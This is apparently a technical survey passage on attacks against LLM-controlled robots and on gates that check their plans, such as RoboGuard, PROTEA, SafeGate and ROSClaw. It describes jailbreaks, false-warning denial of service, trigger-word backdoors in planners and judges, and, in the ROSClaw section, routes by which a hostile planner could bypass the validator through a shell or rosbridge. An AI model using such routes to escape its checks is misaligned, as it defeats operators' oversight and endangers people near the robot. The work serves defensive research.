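If robots share a prompt, an attacker who reaches one robot's camera may gain the use of every robot's permissions. For example, if only Bob may open the knife drawer, a notice in front of Alice can still get Bob to open it. Narrow limits on each robot would still have contained the attack in the kitchen. Carrying three kinds of food to a fridge requires no permission to break anything, so a gate on each robot could block any command to break something without working out whose camera had seen the notice.

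### Warnings that stop the robot

Gates are much less useful against an attacker who only wants the robot to do nothing. In an April study, *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) modelled an attacker with a cheap loudspeaker near a household robot. They inserted short false warnings, worded like something a worried bystander might shout, into the transcript of the robot's microphone audio. They tested the decisions of four vision-language models in simulated scenes, with no physical robot.

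Without a defence, the five most effective warnings stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Two different warnings generally worked better than one warning played twice (97% versus 69% for GPT-5-Nano, and 90% versus 46% for Qwen3-VL). Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. A safety engineer would treat two separate sensors the same way, but here both warnings came from the same attacker. Warnings about something the camera could check, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked. A warning about a fault inside a motor was more convincing because the model had no temperature reading to compare it with.

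The researchers then tried six defensive system prompts. Two reduced stops the most, averaged over the four models:

- One required at least three consistent warnings within five seconds. Stops fell from 68% to 9%, though an attacker could satisfy the rule by playing three warnings.
- One told the model not to act on anything it heard. Stops fell to 12%, but each of the four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings.

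Every prompt that made the robot more resistant to false warnings also made it less responsive to real ones. A false warning and a real one can produce the same transcript, so no instruction about the text can reliably distinguish them.

Some defences also replaced one kind of delay with another. When the prompt told Qwen3-VL to ignore what it heard, it stopped in only 10% of trials, but in 98% it took an action that did not advance the task, usually acknowledging the warning. It also failed to advance the task in about two thirds of trials with the same prompt and no attack, so the false warnings added roughly 32 percentage points.

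Limiting the planner's permissions cannot prevent this attack. A gate can only block commands, and here the harm comes from useful commands that the planner never sends. The stop command has to remain available in almost every situation, because a robot that fails to stop is more dangerous than one that stops too often. Even if the gate did block it, the planner could still send nothing. A fully hostile planner could do the same.

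Other parts of the system have to help. A timer outside the planner can alert a person when the robot makes no progress. Sensors connected to the controller can detect an overheating motor or a person in the way, which reduces reliance on how the planner interprets a shout. Steinberg and Gal recommend such measures, including hardware interlocks and a check on the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model. They did not test any of these measures, and a voice check would also block a stranger's warning about a real danger.

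### The planner's view and the gate's view

All these attacks give the planner false information about the world or its orders. A gate's ability to contain the result depends on whether it relies on the same information.

The earlier bound on harm took the permitted commands to be A(m, s), for mission m and true state s. A real gate never has the true state. It has an estimate, g, from its own sensors and records, so the worst harm from a single command is

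max H(a, s), taken over all a in A(m, g).

The planner can only pick from the commands in A(m, g), however wrong its estimate of the state is. But if g is wrong, the gate selects commands that would be acceptable in a different situation from the one the robot is in.

In tests by Burbano and colleagues, a simulated drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing, one clear and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other roof claiming it was safe. The drone then flew to the roof with the debris in 92% of runs. A gate that measured the roof's surface with a depth sensor could refuse that landing, because the sign doesn't change the depth readings. The sign might also mislead a gate that used a second vision-language model to check the same image.

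For the humanoid that walked towards the computer, a gate that stored the operator's route and worked out the robot's position from its own sensors would block the detour. If the gate took the position from the planner's description instead, an attacker could alter the position too, and the detour would appear to be on the route.

Dorzhiev's false scans would cause errors in any gate that used the same scanner topic. Invented obstacles shrink the set A(m, g), so the gate blocks safe movements and the robot gets stuck. Hiding a real obstacle enlarges the set, so the gate might allow full speed towards a shelf. As Dorzhiev points out, access controls on the topic would keep out forged scans. They would not help with a misleading sign, because a genuine camera reports it accurately.

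Two programs that read the same camera are not independent either. Nagaraja and colleagues' threat model for a wheeled robot includes a device that an attacker with physical access inserts between the camera and the computer. It changes the images before any software receives them, so the planner and the gate would get the same altered picture. Protecting against this requires a second sensor with its own connection to the gate.

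Even a gate with accurate information can act too late. *Not an Accident* (2026) describes how a hijacked goal can bring a humanoid so close to an obstacle, and moving so unfavourably, that its collision filter can no longer prevent the impact.

Limits that don't depend on the robot's reported state avoid part of the problem. If the motor controller enforces a fixed top speed, no false scan or sign can raise it. This slows the robot even in an empty corridor, but gives it more time to react. At constant deceleration, halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

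## RoboGuard and PROTEA: checking a plan before it runs

A top speed enforced by the motor controller limits how hard a robot can hit someone, but not where it goes or what it carries. A check on the whole plan can cover both. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could prompt three planners to produce harmful plans: one for self-driving cars, one on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and one on Unitree's Go2. The attack, RoboPAIR, succeeded in all 35 attempts on each planner, while plain requests for the same actions succeeded between one and five times out of 35.

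RoboGuard and PROTEA are designed to stop such plans before they reach the controller. Each relies on a second language model, so its security depends partly on whether an attacker can mislead that model too.

### How RoboGuard makes general rules specific

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard. Before the robot is deployed, a designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a list of the robot's skills. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid hazardous areas. These rules name no place or object, so a program can't check a plan against them directly.

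While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a graph of the surroundings. The nodes are regions the robot can drive to and objects, including people. Links show which regions connect and which region gives access to an object. RoboGuard passes this graph to its own language model, which turns the rules, one at a time, into constraints on particular commands. If the graph shows a person in region 1, for example, the rule against harm might become a ban on driving to region 1. The model receives neither the user's request nor the planner's conversation, so a persuasive request cannot reach it through either.

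The constraints are formulas in linear temporal logic. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, present temporal logics as languages for specifying what a robot should do over time. Ordinary logic describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic adds operators for a sequence of moments, such as G ("at every step from now on") and F ("at this step or some later one"). An exclamation mark means "not". RoboGuard's instructions to its model include this example:

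G(!goto(region_1))

The part in brackets is true of any step that is not a drive to region 1, and G requires it to be true of every step. Suppose the planner proposes to drive to region 2, inspect a desk there and then drive to region 1. RoboGuard converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state as it processes the steps. This one needs only two states, "acceptable" and "violated". It stays in "acceptable" for the first two steps, then moves to "violated" on the third and can never move back. The plan fails because the automaton finishes in "violated".

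The instructions also suggest a formula to stop the robot blocking a place, here called a:

G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a)))

The formula requires that whenever the robot drives to a location a, some later step is something other than driving to a. A plan that ends at a fire exit therefore fails, and one that passes the exit on the way to an office succeeds. But because the formula applies to commands rather than positions, a plan also succeeds if the robot drives to the exit and then sends its user a message, even though it is still in the doorway. A better formula would require a later drive to somewhere else.

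Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard's last stage looks for a plan that satisfies the constraints and otherwise follows the planner's proposal as closely as possible. For the three-step plan above, that would mean keeping the first two steps. The algorithm they print is cruder. It returns the proposed plan unchanged if the plan passes, and otherwise returns the constraints themselves. Those constraints only prohibit actions, so they don't specify how to finish the errand, and the robot could satisfy them by standing still.

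Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes, even if it is hostile. But the guarantee is useful only if the constraints are right. If the model never wrote a ban on region 1, the automaton will not enforce one.

### RoboGuard under attack

The tests used a planner based on GPT-4o and 70 harmful requests, covering seven kinds of behaviour in ten wordings each. Every request was tried in three simulated settings, which gave 210 tests per attack. In the last four rows of the table, the attacker could revise its request after learning how RoboGuard had responded.

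| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether RoboGuard blocked the plan | not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, and shown the map | not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same, and shown the constraints but not the map | not applicable | 3.8% |
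| The same, and shown both | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all of its harmless tasks, but these were easy ones, such as finding somewhere to sit, counting chairs and checking whether a door was closed. A ban on approaching people would stop a hospital robot from handing a tray to a nurse, because the robot must drive to the region where the nurse is standing. The tests don't show how often RoboGuard would block such work.

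The automaton enforces every constraint correctly, so attacks succeeded only when a constraint was missing or wrong. Some scenes required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate test in the simulated office building, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attacker's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and making its output more random as well raised the rate to 25.7%.

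The 5.2% figure is impressive for a gate that depends on a language model, but a hostile planner could exceed it. The attacker in these tests could influence the plan only by rewording a request, and had only a few rounds to do so. A hostile planner chooses the plan directly and can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.948^20, or about 66%. Real attempts are not independent, because whether a given plan passes depends each time on whether the same correct ban is in place. Retrying is therefore more useful in some rooms than in others, and in some it doesn't help at all.

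Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a real Jackal. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without the gate and in none with it. With zero successes in 35 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, so this result agrees with the simulations but does not show that the gate works better on a real robot than in simulation.

RoboGuard's constraints depend on what the map contains. In one real-world test, the planner was told to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that banned driving to that person's location. An attacker who kept the person off the map would have prevented the ban.

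The researchers list this need for an accurate map as a limitation. None of their attacks altered the map, but false entries like those Liu and colleagues used against planners could mislead RoboGuard if it relied on the same description. The planner may also be able to influence the map. It can inspect an object by asking a vision-language model a question in its own words, and the result can update the map. A hostile planner might use this to affect what RoboGuard's model later reads.

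### A trigger hidden in the planner

All of RoboGuard's tests began with a malicious request, but a planner can also have a backdoor. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack on robots that share a large model on a central server. Each robot adapts the model to its own work with a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that accompanies every request. The attacker supplies poisoned data for training the soft prompt, or takes part in the training, but does not modify the central model or the robot, so an audit of the central model alone would not find the backdoor.

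The researchers trained two trigger words into the soft prompts for each of seven models. When a request contained a trigger, the planner produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and the word. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of plans were clean. In a household simulator, the attack did not lower the average success rate on six ordinary tasks for any of the five models tested, so routine acceptance tests would probably not have revealed it.

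They also ran the compromised planner on a robot arm mounted on a mobile base. Given a request to serve an apple with a trigger word added, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. An attacker still needs a way to get the trigger into a request, but the trigger can be a meaningless word, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions is unlikely to stop it.

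### Judging one step at a time

Several of the same researchers then developed PROTEA, which examines the plan and ignores how the planner produced it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a harmful plan can be hard for a language model to spot. A home contains many objects unrelated to the plan, and the harmful steps may be far apart. In the paper's example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, with unrelated steps in between.

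PROTEA handles such a plan as follows:

1. It removes objects that the plan does not involve from the description of the surroundings.
2. It gives a language model, the judge, the next step along with the current state of the remaining objects and the steps already accepted. The judge classifies the step as malicious or not.
3. If the judge accepts the step, another call to a language model works out how the step would change the objects. PROTEA stores the result in an external memory, outside the model's own context.
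4. It repeats this for each step and stops at the first one that the judge classifies as malicious. The planner can then try again under added restrictions.

In the bleach example, the memory should record after the first step that the cup contains bleach. The judge can then recognise the danger when the coffee is served, however many steps later. This works only if the model that updates the memory keeps track of the bleach.

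To test the design, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans, drawing on 91 behaviours they had written by hand. In the easy cases the harmful steps were consecutive, while in the hard ones at least five harmless steps separated them. None of the plans came from a planner infected with MuTRAP, so the results measure how well a judge recognises this sort of plan, not how well PROTEA stops that attack.

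The PROTEA paper compares its method with a single call that judges the whole plan and the full list of objects at once. Precision is the share of rejected plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge rejected.

| Judge model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
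| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 92.4% | 78.7% | not stated | higher |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | not stated | higher |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | not stated | higher |

Step-by-step judging helped the three models that had missed the most malicious plans, especially when the harmful steps were scattered. On its own, removing irrelevant objects raised their recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans.

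For the GPT and Grok models, PROTEA's extra work mostly produced false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, 7% of rejected plans were harmless under whole-plan judging and 31% under PROTEA, while recall hardly changed. Altaweel and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution about steps judged in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. Errors may also add up over many steps. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless steps would reject 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of harmless 20-step plans if its errors were independent. The researchers still recommend either method for these models, although whole-plan judging did better in their own results.

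False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where malicious plans are rare. If one plan in a thousand were malicious, a judge that caught 95% of malicious plans and wrongly rejected 5% of harmless ones would be wrong in about 98% of its rejections. The owner would soon be tempted to switch the judge off.

The hardest category for every judge was the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone thrown in the bin. Putting a phone in a bin injures nobody, and the owner might want it thrown away if it is broken. In PROTEA's algorithm, the judge does not receive the user's request, so it cannot check whether the user asked for this. These cases call for an authorization check like the one in AuthGuard-R, which compares each action with a mission the operator has signed.

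### SafeGate's task contracts

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that uses a language model to look for hazards but leaves the decision to fixed rules. SafeGate starts with the user's command, before any plan exists. The model examines the command, the scene and the robot's information about the person it is serving. It then lists possible hazards and missing information, such as what is in a bottle that someone has asked for.

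SafeGate then matches each hazard to a library of templates written by people and based loosely on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. Ordinary code makes the decision. It rejects a command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers to a person if critical information is missing or if no template covers a hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command and combines the templates into a task contract, which has three kinds of condition:

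- An invariant must hold throughout the task. For a hot drink, it might be that the cup stays upright.
- A guard must hold before a particular action. The robot might have to confirm that the recipient is awake before handing over the cup.
- An abort condition stops the robot at once, for instance if a child comes within reach.

SafeGate predicts the state after each step of the plan and checks those predictions against the contract. It checks again while the robot works. Once it has halted the robot, it refuses all further actions, so the planner can't override the halt. But it tests invariants after each action, which may be too late if the action does the damage.

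In a benchmark of 230 commands that the researchers wrote, SafeGate accepted 77 of the 83 safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, given the same information in a single prompt, also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate should have deferred on ambiguous commands and asked for more information, but it did so for only 28% of them. Hakki Sevil of the University of West Florida, commenting on RoboPAIR in Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, had stressed the importance of human oversight in sensitive environments. Deferral is useful for such oversight only if it happens at the right moments.

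Obi and colleagues also ran RoboGuard on their benchmark, where it accepted 39 of the 100 unsafe commands. It also accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a separate household simulation. The 2.3% in RoboGuard's own tests measures something different, because those tests subjected a mobile robot to seven kinds of deliberate abuse that its rules covered. Many of the new tasks were dangerous because of something left out of the command, or because of what might happen after the robot had finished. The comparison still shows how much RoboGuard depends on its designer choosing the right general rules.

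The benchmark contained no adversarial prompts, and SafeGate has two likely weaknesses against an attacker. Its model reads the user's command, so a malicious user can try to persuade the model that a hazard is absent. The contract also covers only hazards the model found in the command. If someone asks for a towel and a hostile planner turns on the stove, a contract about fetching towels may contain no condition that applies. SafeGate defends better against a planner that causes harm while carrying out its assigned task, because the contract is already set when the planner produces its output.

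### Harmless steps that add up

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, tested an attack called Blindfold, which requests only actions that look ordinary but have a harmful combined effect. On each of eight models, over 80% of the requests got past a prompt-based safeguard. Of those, 60% to 75% had the intended effect in simulation, depending on the model.

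The researchers then tried three other defences with GPT-4o as the planner. An input and output filter let through 86.1% of the attacks, and a method that steers the model towards safer wording let through 88.7%. Checking the output against formal safety rules worked best, but 76.5% still passed. In a test on a real robot arm, with harmless objects standing in for people and dangerous materials, the planner accepted 18 of 20 attacks and the arm carried out 12. The arm's built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were on throughout, but they could not prevent harm that depended on which object the arm moved and where it moved it.

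A formal rule can cover a sequence of steps if its author thinks of the sequence. For the cup of bleach, a suitable formula would be

G(pour(bleach, cup) → G(!serve(cup)))

which means that once bleach has gone into the cup, the robot must never serve from it. A practical version would also allow for washing the cup. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A robot with 50 possible actions has 2,500 ordered pairs of actions and 125,000 ordered triples, and neither a designer nor a language model can write a rule for every dangerous one.

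PROTEA's memory removes the need to list combinations in advance, but it resets with each plan. An attacker could have the robot pour the bleach during one job and serve the coffee during the next. PROTEA could then catch the attack only if the robot's description of its surroundings still recorded what was in the cup. Huang, Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread Blindfold's commands over several turns, so a gate needs a record that lasts beyond a single plan.

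Narrower permissions reduce the problem, because blocking any one step prevents a harmful combination. A robot that serves coffee doesn't need bleach, so a gate can deny it permission to pick up the bottle without having to recognise the harmful sequence that would follow.

### Can an attacker mislead the checker?

RoboGuard, PROTEA and SafeGate all include a language model in the trusted computing base. One objection is that this model has the same weaknesses as the planner it checks. How serious this is depends on what the model reads and how much its output affects the final decision.

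| | RoboGuard | PROTEA | SafeGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Which commands to ban in this place | Whether each step is malicious | Which hazards a command involves |
| What the model reads | General rules, robot's skills, map | Steps of the plan, relevant objects | User's command, scene, user's details |
| What fixed code does | Checks the plan against the bans | Stops at the first rejected step | Decides on the command and checks the plan against the contract |
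| How a harmful plan could pass | A ban is missing or the map is false | The judge accepts the step | The contract omits the hazard |

Judge models have been compromised in experiments, though not on robots. *BadJudge* (2025) planted triggers in language models that score other models' answers. In one setting, the attack's success rate rose from zero to about 94%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary answers. Merging the compromised judge with another model removed the effect. The survey by Huang and colleagues warns about checkers from the planner's own model family, and this warning applies to RoboGuard's tests, in which GPT-4o both planned and wrote the constraints.

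Ravichandran and colleagues isolate RoboGuard's model so that an attacker who talks to the planner can't also talk to the model. Even an attacker who could read the constraints and the map succeeded only 5.2% of the time. Isolation is a good defense against jailbreaks, but it doesn't protect against a trigger planted in RoboGuard's own model or false entries in the map.

PROTEA has a weaker answer. It assumes the judge can be trusted and never tests it against attack. It argues for using a language model on the grounds that formal rules take expert knowledge to write and rarely carry over to new settings. But the judge has to read the plan, and a hostile planner could word the plan to persuade it. There is little room for persuasion if each step consists of an action from a fixed list and the name of a known object, and ordinary code would have to enforce that format before the judge received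 the plan. PROTEA's published algorithm instead gives the list of valid actions to the judge along with everything else.

The two designs also differ in how easily a person can review them. RoboGuard's constraints exist before the plan does, so an engineer can read them and notice that a ban is missing. They explicitly define the set of permitted commands, A(m, g). PROTEA's permitted set is whatever the judge would accept, and an engineer can explore it only by submitting plans and seeing which ones pass. That makes it much harder to say what the worst permitted harm would be. However, PROTEA might catch a danger that no rule anticipated.

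Nobody has to choose between a language model and a fixed limit. ROSClaw, for instance, checks commands against a permitted list and speed limits without using a model. Call the set of commands that such a gate allows A_fixed, and the set that a checking model accepts A_model. If a command must pass both checks, the permitted set is

A = A_fixed ∩ A_model,

which can never be larger than A_fixed. An attacker who takes over the checking model can make it accept everything, but the fixed limit still holds. The attacker can also make it reject everything, which stops the robot. Used this way, the model can only take permissions away, and the worst harm from any single command depends on how tightly someone has drawn the fixed limit.

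## ROSClaw: permitted commands and speed limits between model and robot

ROSClaw, a plugin for OpenClaw, provides a fixed limit of this kind for robots that run ROS 2. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks with software tools. A user sends an ordinary message through an app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and the model turns it into robot commands. Open Robotics' *ROS News for the Week of February 23rd, 2026* (2026) announced the first release and warned readers to use it at their own risk. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, March 2026) describes the design and reports tests on three robots.

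### Eight tools and a validator

ROSClaw gives the planner eight tools. Four only gather information, by reading a topic, taking a camera image, looking up a setting or listing the robot's topics. The other four publish to a topic, call a service, send an action goal or change a setting. These four are much broader than the typed commands that would have contained the spoken attack on Unitree's humanoid, because the planner supplies the topic or service name. Most of the restriction therefore has to come from the validator, ordinary code that checks each call before it runs.

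According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, a plugin can register a function, called a hook, that OpenClaw runs before every tool call. The hook receives the tool's name and the values the planner has filled in, and it can block the call.

ROSClaw's validator first checks the requested topic, service or action against an allowlist of everything the planner may use. For the TurtleBot3, the list let the planner publish wheel speeds, send goals to the navigation software Nav2, and read the robot's position, laser scanner and cameras. The researchers disabled all service calls and changes to settings. The ban on changing settings is important because ROS 2 programs often keep their own limits there, so a planner that could raise Nav2's top speed could make the robot drive faster without breaking ROSClaw's speed limit.

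If the command sets wheel speeds directly, the validator also checks the numbers. It allows a forward speed v and a turning rate ω only if

|v| ≤ 1.0 m/s and |ω| ≤ 1.5 radians per second (about 86 degrees per second).

Suppose the planner asks the robot to drive forward at 1.5 m/s:

1. ROSClaw starts a log entry for the attempted call.
2. The validator finds the wheel-speed topic on the allowlist.
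3. It compares 1.5 with 1.0 and decides to block the call.
4. The robot receives nothing. The planner receives the reason for the refusal and can try again.

The planner has to make a new request because the validator does not reduce the speed to 1.0 m/s itself. Some planners instead repeat the blocked command unchanged, which caused 19% of all failures on ordinary tasks and 31% of those with Llama 4. ROSClaw does not limit retries, though Cardenas and colleagues plan to add a limit.

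The validator must also handle values that aren't numbers. Malformed values, such as text in a speed field, caused 38% of Llama 4's failures. In some programming languages, testing whether such a value is greater than 1.0 returns false, so code that blocks only speeds above the limit would let it through. Code that allows only numbers up to the limit is safer.

Because logging starts before the decision, blocked attempts stay on record. A separate emergency stop command halts the robot whatever the planner is doing.

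### Tests on three robots

The researchers connected four models to a TurtleBot3 and to Unitree's Go2 and G1. They wrote ten adversarial prompts, such as demands for maximum speed or instructions to the planner to disregard its safety rules. Each model received every prompt ten times on the TurtleBot3 and five times on each Unitree robot. The first three columns of figures show how many prompts led to at least one blocked command. The last two columns cover only the TurtleBot3.

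| Model | TurtleBot3 | Go2 | G1 | Blocked commands per prompt | Median excess request, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 1.21 | 1.57 |

No blocked command reached a robot, and the averages imply about 249 blocked commands on the TurtleBot3 alone. This is expected from a check that compares two numbers, and the counting method almost guarantees it. The researchers identified forbidden commands from the validator's own decisions to block, so they would not have counted a command that reached the motors by another route. The result shows that the validator worked on the calls it received.

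The speed limit was also too high to reduce the TurtleBot3's top speed. The tests used the Waffle Pi version, which can reach only about 0.26 m/s, roughly a quarter of the limit, so it could not have driven at 1.5 m/s even without ROSClaw.

ROSClaw blocked commands from Llama 4 almost five times as often as commands from GPT-5.2 under the same instructions and limits, so an operator who relied on the model alone to stay within the limits would get very different protection after changing models. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). All four models had higher block rates on the Unitree robots, which Cardenas and colleagues attribute to those robots' wider range of possible actions.

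The tests used a fixed list of prompts that a reckless user might type, whereas RoboPAIR keeps revising a request until it works. Rewording a request cannot get a 1.5 m/s command past a 1.0 m/s limit, but it matters a great deal for harm within the limits, which the tests did not measure. If a planner had driven the robot into someone's legs at 0.9 m/s, no command would have been blocked, and the tests would have counted the planner as well behaved.

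### ROSA, and showing the planner its limits

The researchers compared ROSClaw with ROSA, an assistant from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how ROSA lets operators inspect and run ROS robots in ordinary language, and reports trials on a robot dog in the laboratory's Mars Yard, a snake-like explorer indoors and a wheeled robot in simulation.

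ROSA comes without tools for physical control, and developers add the ones they need. Its standard tools can still do harm because they can stop programs, call services and change settings. A hostile planner could shut down an obstacle detector without sending a motion command. Developers can set a blacklist of names of programs, topics and services that the tools should leave out. The planner can add names to this list but not remove any.

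A blacklist misses anything nobody thought to list, as a rule against naming Tymshare's billing file would. ROSClaw uses an allowlist, so a new service is unavailable until someone permits it. Royce and colleagues leave emergency stops and collision avoidance to developers, and say that ROSA alone cannot guarantee that a robot won't injure anyone.

For the comparison, ROSClaw and ROSA both used GPT-5.2 on a TurtleBot3, with the same speed limits and allowlist. ROSClaw normally gives the planner the numerical limits and ROSA does not, so the researchers tested each system with and without giving the planner that information.

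| System | Planner told the limits? | Ordinary tasks completed | Adversarial prompts with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 84.0% | 9% |
| ROSClaw | No | 82.5% | 12% |
| ROSA | Yes | 75.5% | 14% |
| ROSA | No | 73.0% | 22% |

The systems differ by 13 percentage points in their normal forms, but by only 5 (9% against 14%) when ROSA's planner is also told the limits. GPT-5.2 and Claude also differ by 5 points, on the same number of prompts. The table therefore gives only weak evidence that ROSClaw's design discourages forbidden requests in any way other than telling the planner the limits.

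Stating the limits to the planner is still worthwhile, because it takes only a line of text and a cooperative planner then wastes fewer calls. It gives no protection against a hostile planner, which can use the number to stay just below the limit.

### What the limits leave open

ROSClaw's basic limits do not depend on the mission m or on the gate's estimate g of the robot's situation. False signs and scans therefore cannot loosen them, but the limits also allow the same commands in a crowded ward as in an empty warehouse, whatever the errand.

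The largest gap is in how ROSClaw handles navigation goals. When the planner sends Nav2 a destination, the validator checks that the planner may use the navigation action but does not check the destination. Nav2 then publishes the wheel speeds itself, so they bypass ROSClaw, and Nav2's own settings determine the robot's speed. Nav2 would normally steer around obstacles, but it does not check whether the robot should go to the loading dock with the medicine on board. Limits tied to one mission, like those in AuthGuard-R, address this.

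Cardenas and colleagues say that developers can add rules to the validator, such as forbidden zones or a maximum number of commands per minute. They also supply an optional guard that uses the laser scanner to block forward motion when an obstacle is within 0.35 metres. If the guard checks only when the planner issues a command, a command to drive at 1.0 m/s for one second, issued 0.4 metres from a wall, would pass the check, and the robot would hit the wall unless another program stopped it. The planner could not stop the robot in time, because its turns took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average.

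*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) describes a runtime governance layer that checks each command against a policy and, once the command has passed, monitors the robot as it works. The layer can interrupt the task, return the robot to an earlier state or hand control to a person.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. ROSClaw's perfect score covers only commands that its validator had already caught, so it doesn't show that ROSClaw is better. When conditions changed during a task, the robot always continued unsafely without the layer, and still did so in 22.2% of cases with it. The layer detected 61.3% of violations during execution. The alternatives, including one modelled on RoboGuard, did just as well at checking commands beforehand, but they detected no violations during execution because they had no checks at that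 stage. A navigation goal that becomes dangerous halfway therefore needs monitoring like the layer's. Qin and colleagues also found a trade-off between detection and continuation.

### Other routes from OpenClaw to the robot

An attacker who takes over the language model cannot directly alter the validator, because the model runs on a provider's servers or in separate software. The agent program around the model is much less separated from the validator. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* states that plugins run in the same process as the Gateway, the program that runs the agent, and that owners should treat them as trusted code. GitLab's security notice *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (3 March 2026) confirms that this was already true when the ROSClaw study appeared.

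ROSClaw's validator therefore shares a process with the agent program and every other installed plugin. A malicious plugin or a serious flaw in the Gateway could disable the check, so all of this code belongs to the trusted computing base. The Simplex design instead isolates the trusted part.

A hostile planner could bypass the validator more easily through a shell. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the program is set up by default as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. It runs the agent's system commands on the Gateway's computer without asking for approval or using a sandbox.

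According to PlaiPin's *RosClaw*, the project's public page, the plugin sends its commands to rosbridge, a program that accepts ROS messages over a network connection and passes them to the robot. The page's set-up instructions mention no password for this connection. From the shell, a planner could contact rosbridge directly and send a wheel speed that the validator never receives. It might also be able to edit the allowlist.

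Cardenas and colleagues do not say whether they turned off OpenClaw's other tools for their tests. Their hook runs before every tool call, so it could also block the shell tool, but their published policy covers only ROS 2 interfaces. An operator can remove the shell tool in OpenClaw's settings or confine it to a sandbox, which has no network access by default. OpenClaw also advises owners to prevent agents that handle untrusted content from scheduling jobs, because scheduled jobs keep running after the original conversation ends.

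The emergency stop may depend on some of the same software. The project page describes it as a chat command that bypasses the AI, so it would still have to pass through the Gateway and rosbridge. If an attacker shut down either program, the command would probably not reach the robot, though a physical stop button wired to the motors would still work.

Moving the allowlist to the robot's side would close some of these routes. Schott, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do this in *ROS2 Connect* for robots that people operate over the internet. A server on the robot's local network checks the remote user's credentials, then forwards only the topics, services and actions on its list. Shell access to the planner's computer would not be enough to add to that list. However, the server doesn't check speeds, and the researchers measured its delays rather than its resistance to attack.

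*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the gate outside the agent that the model controls. Its smallest version has only three tools, which let the planner observe, mark a point and move to it. After each action that changes the surroundings, the planner must get a new observation before it can act again. The experiments measured how many manipulation tasks the system could complete, so its security is still an open question.

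### ROS 2's own access control

*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of tools for setting up ROS 2's optional access controls. The tools turn on security features in DDS, the messaging standard the robot uses.

Each participant in the network receives a private key and a certificate signed by an authority that the robot's owner controls. Participants prove their identities to one another with these keys and encrypt their messages. Each also has a signed permissions file that lists the topics it may publish to or read from. The sample file in ROS's *Setting access controls* permits a demonstration program to publish to a few named topics and denies everything else. The program cannot give itself more permissions, because an edited file would no longer match its signature.

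On a robot with ROSClaw, the planner's commands enter the message system through rosbridge, so rosbridge would need the restricted permissions. A planner that bypassed the validator could then reach only the topics and actions that rosbridge may use. The planner could still request 1.5 m/s, because permission to publish wheel speeds covers every speed.

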